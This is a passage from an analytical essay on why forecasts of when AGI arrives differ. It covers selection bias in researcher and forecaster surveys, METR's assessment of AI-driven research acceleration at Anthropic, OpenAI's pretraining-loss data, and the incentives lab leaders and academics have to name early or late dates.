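Several researchers criticised the 2023 sample in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because he thought many assumed that AI is an existential threat. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do work. She suspected that people who answer are more junior or more eager to be heard, and she pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others noted that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

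Mitchell was right that respondents were more junior, at least by citations. Some evidence goes against her on the choice of conferences, since adding four venues to the original two changed the HLMI date by only about three months. But all six publish mainly technical work, so ethics researchers could still give different dates.

AI Impacts replies that people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts also points to another survey of similar size that had a 4% response rate.

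These replies are fairly convincing about keen respondents, but less so about people like Dietterich who reject the premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to an earlier poll in much the same way, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 answered, and two cited consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts estimates from this that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and thinks even that is unlikely.

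Suppose the 10% is right, and all of those people, who would make up 8.5% of the field, think HLMI will never arrive. The whole field would then reach a 50% chance only when everyone else reached about 55%, which happens by 2057 at the latest on ESPAI's pooled curve. Sceptical refusals could therefore matter much more than the regional imbalance. They would also make the field's true date later than the published one, as would an excess of respondents who worry about AI, if such people tend to expect HLMI sooner. If the critics are right, the real gap between researchers and Metaculus is larger than the published gap.

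### Who forecasts AGI on a platform

Much less is known about Metaculus users. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), a study of epidemic forecasts by 47 of them, puts the community at about 15,000 forecasters and notes that Metaculus collects no demographic data on them. By October 2022, 314 people had forecast the main AGI question, about 2% of a community that size, and they had chosen the question themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that platforms may attract particular kinds of technologists, but gives no figures on who they are.

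Information about superforecasters is slightly better. *ForecastBench* (2024) cites an earlier description of them as 83% men and 74% US citizens, with an average age of 40. If Metaculus users are similar, their nationality makes their early dates harder to explain. Without the Asian graduates, ESPAI's date would be about four years later, so a mostly American group should give later dates than ESPAI's international one, other things being equal.

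The open forecasting survey for 2025 is the best source on who volunteers to forecast AI. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom had heard about it on X or in the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Of the 421, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

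In ESPAI, half of the researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI chose 2043 or later, while only about a tenth of the open survey's participants gave a date after 2040. Three-quarters of the open survey's participants saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

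ESPAI invited everyone with a recent paper, while AI Digest's open survey reached people who already followed AI forecasting. Most of the open survey's participants worked in AI or had studied it, so the gap isn't simply between people who know the technology and hobby forecasters.

It isn't clear how much of the 17-year difference between the two surveys' HLMI dates comes from recruitment. The definitions may differ, because Epoch AI gives the open survey's definition of HLMI in nearly the same words as ESPAI's, but the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. The open survey's participants also made their forecasts more than a year after the 2023 ESPAI round, and researchers' dates had moved 13 years in the 14 months before that round. The best comparison would be the HLMI date from ESPAI's December 2024 round, which took place at about the same time as the open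 survey, but AI Impacts has not yet published it.

Superforecasters recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute gave later dates than the volunteers on Metaculus, by 21 years in 2022 and about 23 years in spring 2026. The definitions differ, but both gaps are at least as large as the one between researchers and Metaculus. The gaps fit well with the explanation that people interested in AI are more likely to volunteer and also expect AGI sooner, though learning more about AI could also lead people to give earlier dates.

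### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

A similar gap existed among AI researchers before OpenAI was founded. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, analysed public predictions of human-level AI made since 2000, including those of 13 people who worked specifically on AGI and 16 other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than the other group's, and about 85% of them gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups had held the same views, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

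The data were rough because a colleague had sorted people into groups quickly, from his own knowledge and some searching, and he probably already knew some of the dates they had predicted. Grace also found that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people in more random surveys. This applies to lab leaders too, since readers hear only from those who choose to name a year.

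*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that gave four groups the same questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. They answered questions about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
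| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group gave a date of 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors, and its members were more than twice as likely to respond. The group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the poll's overall median was also 2040. The most-cited authors gave the same date, 2050, as the ordinary members of a national association.

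Müller and Bostrom also pressed 28 non-respondents from two of the groups to reply, and three did. Two were highly cited authors, whose dates were about 25 years earlier than their group's median. The third had attended the philosophy conference and gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. Three people are far too few to show whether the missing answers would have made the overall result earlier or later.

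AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains as follows why AGI researchers give earlier dates than others. A person's date depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic among them are more likely to work on AGI. AGI researchers would then give earlier dates even if they knew no more about AI than others.

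A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 200 expect AGI within ten years, 300 expect it in ten to 20 years, and 500 expect it later. If 10% of the first group, 3% of the second and 0.4% of the third join an AGI company, it gets 20, 9 and 2 people from them. Almost two-thirds of its staff then expect AGI within ten years, compared with a fifth of the field, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The average of all 1,000 forecasts is unchanged. As AI Impacts points out, the bias arises when the selected people make more of the predictions that others hear.

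AI Impacts treats the gap of about two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as an upper limit on selection bias, because the gap probably has other causes too. The current gap between researchers and lab leaders is 17 to 21 years, so selection could in principle account for nearly all of it. The older gap also makes it harder to attribute the current one to lab leaders' access to unreleased models, since people at AGI conferences in 2012 had no frontier models to look at.

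### Telling selection from other explanations

Grace considered two other explanations for the AGI researchers' early dates. They might be better informed, or they might underestimate how long their own project will take, which is known as the planning fallacy. She suggested that each explanation should produce a different pattern in the dates. In the invented example below, seven people represent each group, and each number is how many years one person expects AGI to take.

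| Group | Expected waits in years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in general | 5, 10, 15, 30, 45, 70, 120 | 30 |
| AGI researchers, if the planning fallacy halves every wait | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 15, 22.5, 35, 60 | 15 |
| AGI researchers, if selection favours people with short waits | 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 30, 70 | 15 |
| AGI researchers, if they are better informed | 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 15 |

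The median is the same under all three explanations, so it can't distinguish between them, but the extremes differ. Selection changes how many people hold each view but can't produce a date earlier than any in the wider field, whereas the planning fallacy can. Better information should bring the dates closer together and remove those that informed people can rule out.

In practice, one or two people determine the extremes, and Grace concluded that all three explanations roughly fitted her data. It is no easier to tell which explanation fits today's lab leaders. Some ESPAI respondents expected HLMI within a few years, so the leaders' dates fall within the field's range, and selection could have produced them. The leaders' dates also span a much narrower range than researchers' dates, as they would if the leaders were better informed. But selection can narrow the range too, and only a handful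 of leaders have named a year.

There doesn't seem to be a published survey that asks lab employees for AGI dates. The nearest substitutes are the old AGI conference poll and the industry members of ESPAI and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Neither ESPAI nor the panel found that industry researchers gave clearly different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree strongly about timelines. So if labs select for people who expect AGI early, they do so loosely or mainly among their leaders.

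### Whether early belief is a sign of insight

People who joined a lab because they expected AGI soon may have noticed something their colleagues missed, such as how reliably models improve with more computing power. If so, the labs selected for good judgement about AI, and an outsider who discounts lab employees' dates as selection bias is discarding evidence.

A survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, which Müller and Bostrom cite, gives this some support. The respondents were about as optimistic as any group at the time, and their median date for a machine that could pass a third-grade exam was 2030. Language models could do that years earlier, so even this group was too cautious about at least one milestone.

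If early AGI dates reflect insight, the people who give them should also be better at forecasting AI over the next year or two. Epoch AI found no such advantage in the open survey for 2025, in which participants forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and other measures for the end of the year. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants overall did well on benchmarks. For example, they expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their revenue forecasts were much too low. They expected $16 billion a year across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the figure reached $30.4 billion.

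This is some evidence against the claim of insight, but the test was limited. Nearly everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so the test compared people with very early dates to people with early ones, not to typical NeurIPS authors. One year of benchmark scores may also not reflect what they disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ less about how fast scores will rise than about how much high scores mean. Some people with early dates did rank near the top. The AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, counting only those who agreed to share their names.

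People differed more in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the domain experts gave earlier AGI dates than the other group and also predicted AI progress more accurately. Together with the 2009 poll, this suggests that people drawn to the subject have been less wrong about AI than outsiders, even if the earliest believers among them have no clear advantage over the rest. The insiders' dates deserve some extra weight, but probably not so much that we can ignore how they came to be in the group.

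Labs could test whether selection or learning explains their employees' early AGI dates by asking new employees for a date on their first day and again a year later. If selection explains them, new employees should give early dates on the first day. If their dates move earlier over the year, and the dates of similar people outside the labs don't, they are probably learning something at work or adopting their colleagues' views.

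## What lab leaders know that others do not

Even if people join labs because they already expect AGI soon, they may then see things there that justify the expectation. The argument that private information explains lab leaders' early dates has three premises:

1. Labs see important results before outsiders do.
2. Those results favour earlier dates for AGI.
3. Leaders base their dates on those results.

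If all three are true, outsiders who learn what the labs know should move their dates towards the leaders', and leaders should have started naming early dates only after they had the results.

Until late 2026, labs published little about their internal progress, so nobody could easily check whether outsiders would change their forecasts if they had that information. Then METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later released similar data for Anthropic.

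### Unreleased models, inputs and the speed of research

Most obviously, a lab knows about its unreleased models, which it can test weeks or months before the public can use them. Its lead in ability may still be small. dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found two unreleased models that shared dates with public ones, probably because they were versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's rate of about 29 points a year. But a lab that has finished a new model and released no version of it could be several months ahead.

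A lab also knows how much computing power it used to train its models and how efficient its algorithms have become. Outsiders have to estimate both. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and better algorithms accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

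Knowing how much of a lab's progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms matters most to forecasters who expect a chip shortage. Suppose a lab's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grows 12-fold each year. Suppose also that outsiders think compute quadruples and efficiency triples, when in fact compute doubles and efficiency grows six-fold. Both splits produce the same past growth. But if training compute stopped growing, a further 1,000-fold gain would take 6.3 years at the outsiders' rate for efficiency and 3.9 years at the actual rate.

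The true difference would probably be smaller, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Forecasters who only extrapolate benchmark scores wouldn't change their dates, because their method doesn't use the split.

Finally, a lab can measure how much AI is speeding up its own research. It could therefore see signs of a coming acceleration in progress before they appear in benchmark scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and outsiders had no good way to estimate one from the other.

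### What a lead can explain and what acceleration can

If an insider and an outsider agree about the pace of progress, but the insider has seen models ahead of the public ones, the insider should expect AGI sooner by the length of that lead. A six-month lead moves the date by six months, whether the outsider expects AGI in four years or in 30.

Evidence about the pace of progress changes the forecast much more. If progress remains *r* times as fast as the outsider assumed, the wait falls from *T* to *T*/*r*. It falls further if the acceleration compounds because better AI speeds up research on the next AI. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles every year. After *t* years, the lab will have made as much progress as it would have made in 2(2^*t* − 1)/ln 2 years at the old pace. After three years, that is about 20 years' worth.

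The table applies these calculations to three forecasts, counting from the end of 2026. The 2 is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and 1.3 and 3 are the ends of the range it considers plausible.

| Forecast | Years left | With a six-month lead | Pace 1.3 times | Pace 2 times | Pace 3 times | Pace 2 times and doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, about 2057 | 30 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 15 | 10 | 3.5 |
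| ESPAI researchers (HLMI), 2047 | 20 | 19.5 | 15.4 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Metaculus, late 2030 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A lab's lead in models could not plausibly explain the 16-year gap between the ESPAI and Metaculus dates. If the pace of research doubled and then held steady, the ESPAI date would move ten years earlier and the Metaculus date two, which would cut the gap to eight years. If the acceleration compounded, the gap would fall to less than two years. So a lab leader and a researcher could agree about today's models and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because the leader has seen evidence that AI is speeding up research and the researcher hasn't.

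These figures are upper limits. They are based on the assumption that the forecaster expected progress to continue at the old pace, but Metaculus users, at least, had probably allowed for some acceleration by mid-2026. They also depend on AGI being reachable by improving current methods. A researcher who gives a late date because she thinks current methods lack something important has little reason to change that date when progress on those methods speeds up.

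### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a lab's research so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

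The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

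METR combined this with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on those tasks reflects AI's general usefulness.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

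Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely state its overall conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Even someone who saw everything METR saw might therefore be unsure how fast Anthropic was moving.

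Anthropic produced a public and a private version of one document, and comparing them gives a rare measure of how much a lab holds back. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The private version supports a somewhat earlier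 date for AGI than the public one does, but the numbers in the two versions were close.

### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

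Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor. Making that progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that they need roughly ten times as much in total, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

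The match is less impressive than it looks, because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

### Disputes over what caused the acceleration

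In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounted for less than half of that acceleration, not 80%. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and some of that labor is human. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, which is compatible with his argument about compute for experiments. If he's right, the acceleration will be harder to sustain, because a lab has to keep buying chips as fast as its AI improves.

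nostalgebraist raises a bigger challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025, but the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. Anthropic may just have adopted reasoning models later, in which case its faster progress need not be the result of AI helping with research. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account reasonably well.

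The cause of the faster pace matters for the table above. Adopting a method that a competitor already uses speeds a lab up once, without compounding, but if the cause is AI doing research, the pace should keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

nostalgebraist also notes that anyone could have found the break in public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures back in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks those models mattered more than the change suggests. With public models alone, a sceptic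 could argue that one unusually good model, Mythos, had caused a single jump and the trend was otherwise unchanged. dprkay finds that a jump fits the data well too, but only if the trend afterwards is also about 1.6 times as steep.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Loss measures how bad its predictions are. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of two matches the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

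In late November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. OpenAI also included an internal model with a lower loss than any model it had released.

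People at OpenAI could have seen the change about nine months before outsiders did. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, in the same data, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A forecaster who had seen only those figures in 2025 would have had a reason to give a later date. The company's leaders kept giving early dates, perhaps because reinforcement learning was going well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

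For the same reason, a sevenfold change in the loss trend doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which a measure of single predictions would miss. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set was small.

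gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information already explained most of the change. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes an old problem and then applies its backlog of ideas would produce a steep fall in loss for a while, without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that METR should have considered it. If it is, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

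### How outsiders reacted

METR's report created a natural experiment by giving many forecasters new information about a lab at the same time. Several had recorded their expectations beforehand. In April, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain in productivity, if real, would radically shorten his timelines. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. In the spring, Todd also wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

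The AI Futures Project had published forecasts less than three months before METR's report. In a later post, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the project's most aggressive, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. He had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. After METR's report, all the post's contributors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they named the report as the biggest single reason.

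They also estimated the date from the new data in several ways. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a smaller acceleration in May.

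Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano gave three days of talks on the situation and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that others treated as one. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Labs had roughly doubled their pace without running short of compute for experiments, which is evidence against the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage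 could still come later.

Mowshowitz hardly changed his own forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he was surprised that so many people were surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their internal evidence pointed to rapid progress, and he thinks forecasters should have believed them. He notes that many people remain sceptical.

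Forecasters who expected AGI-like systems around 2029 to 2031 therefore moved their dates by roughly one to three years. The gap between Metaculus and lab leaders is about the same size, so private information could explain all of it. But the forecasters in this experiment saw only METR's verdict on the hidden evidence, and AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem had given them another reason to change their dates that autumn. They also already followed AI closely. LEAP asked its experts about AGI in April and May, so their answers can't show how more sceptical people would have reacted.

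### Early dates before the evidence

The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic dates from October 2025 onwards, and the break in OpenAI's loss from February 2026, so neither can explain dates that leaders gave earlier. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His prediction has held up well so far, and he based it on estimates of the human brain's operations per second that anyone could have looked up.

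Even in 2026, lab leaders don't always cite private evidence. Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he reached this forecast reluctantly, by looking at "all the publicly available information". He can't forget what he sees at Anthropic, and he may have cited only public sources because he couldn't discuss the rest. But if public evidence is enough to support his date, an outsider could reach it without inside knowledge.

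Anthropic's internal measurements in the spring also gave little support to early dates. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research thought this estimate was much too pessimistic, and METR's finding in November suggests that it was. Amodei had written about three months before the estimate that powerful AI could be one to two years away. He must have had other reasons, such as the steady improvement of models over many years, which outsiders could also see.

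Not everyone with access to a lab gives an early date. Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives 2040. His forecast is only a weak objection to the idea that inside information leads to earlier dates, because an employee may see only a small part of a company's results, while its leaders see most of them. Google DeepMind had also released nothing comparable to METR's study. The uncertainty among Anthropic's researchers is a stronger objection, since they were discussing the same evidence as METR.

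The labs also chose what to disclose. Partway through METR's study, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A lab whose progress had slowed would have less reason to invite METR in, so outsiders may be hearing mainly from the labs that are moving fastest. The redactions, however, probably make progress look slower than it is. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors, and the most helpful information would be about methods that work unusually well.

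Private information therefore seems able to explain up to about three years of the difference between lab leaders and outsiders in late 2026. It seems to explain very little of the 16-year gap between Metaculus and the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023, because Metaculus users had no access to the labs either. The new evidence could still make the researchers' date much earlier if they accept it. By the calculation in the table, a researcher who expected HLMI in 2047 and now believes progress has permanently doubled in speed should expect it in 2036 or 2037.

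## Incentives to name an early or a late date

Lab leaders who have seen strong internal results may still have reasons to exaggerate them. Their companies need money, staff and political support, which are easier to get if people think AGI is near. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard executives' dates as "marketing spin", and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

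An incentive can affect the date someone gives in several ways. An executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 and tells investors 2028 is lying. If her median is 2034 and she mentions only that AGI might come "as early as 2028", that is selective emphasis. She might also come to believe the 2028 date because her company depends on it and she pays more attention to good news than to bad, which is motivated belief and involves no dishonesty.

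| | Date she gives in private | After she leaves the company | How the company spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Later than in public | Moves later at once | As if AGI were far off |
| Selective emphasis | The same early year, with a later median | She states the median more readily | For a range of dates |
| Motivated belief | The same as in public | Moves later slowly, if at all | As if AGI were near |

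An executive with good evidence for an early date would look almost the same as one who believes in it because she benefits from it. Their behaviour might differ only after they leave the company, because losing the salary removes the second executive's reason for her belief but not the first's.

### The hype argument

Critics of lab leaders' dates usually argue along these lines:

1. An early date helps a lab raise money, recruit staff and get politicians' attention.
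2. Lab leaders know this, and a date that turns out to be wrong costs them little.
3. They therefore state earlier dates than they believe.

Any exaggeration by lab leaders would be four years at most if they privately agree with Metaculus, but 17 to 21 years if they privately agree with the researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The larger exaggeration would be much harder to hide.

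Musk fits the argument best. He names the earliest date of any lab leader. According to Air Mail, xAI was spending a billion dollars a month more than it earned in mid-2025, and SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Early dates don't always bring in money. PC Gamer quotes a January 2018 email, released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. OpenAI wanted another $35–50 million in computing credits at the time. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical". GeekWire reports that Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

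Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, after Scott became very worried that Google was ahead in training models. According to notes by the OpenAI executive Mira Murati, Altman told employees in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. So fear of a competitor and evidence of sales seem to have persuaded Microsoft more than talk of imminent AGI did. But Microsoft could consult its own AI researchers, so such talk may persuade other investors more easily.

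The evidence on recruitment is thinner. In a 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wrote that the company needed a significant result within six to nine months so that key talent would take notice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says many recruits joined the company because of its responsible practices. Neither statement includes a date for AGI. An early date could still help recruitment, because a graduate student who expects AGI in three years has a reason to join a lab now instead of finishing her doctorate.

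The essay *AGI Hype* makes the political version of this argument, and its subtitle says that industry benefits when policy focuses on existential risk. A commenter on the essay describes a problem for people who sincerely believe that AGI is near and dangerous, and that developers should therefore stop, which is that policymakers and funders seem to hear that AGI is near and ignore the call to stop. A warning can work as an advertisement even if the speaker didn't intend it to, so a lab's benefit from an early date is weak evidence of why its leader gave that date.

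80,000 Hours accepts that company leaders want to hype their work, but argues against ignoring them, because they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Another argument against dismissing their dates is that investors and employees will eventually stop believing someone who keeps missing them. Musk's record suggests this can take a long time. He missed his 2025 deadline for AI smarter than any human, and SpaceX was still able to plan a share sale in 2026.

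### Incentives for researchers, forecasters and traders

Academics have reasons to name late dates. A professor who says 2030 could be publicly wrong in a few years, while one who says 2070 will probably retire before anyone can check, unless AGI comes first. Some academics also have an incentive to believe in a late date, just as executives have an incentive to believe in an early one, because they work on other approaches and would lose funding and status if large language models turned out to be enough. *AGI Hype* cites a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

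ESPAI publishes its respondents' answers without their names, so a researcher doesn't risk her reputation by answering 2030. Concern for her reputation could affect her answer only if it had already changed what she believes. A survey team could measure the direct effect of this concern on answers by asking half of a sample to answer anonymously and the other half to let the team publish their names with their dates, but nobody seems to have done this for AGI.

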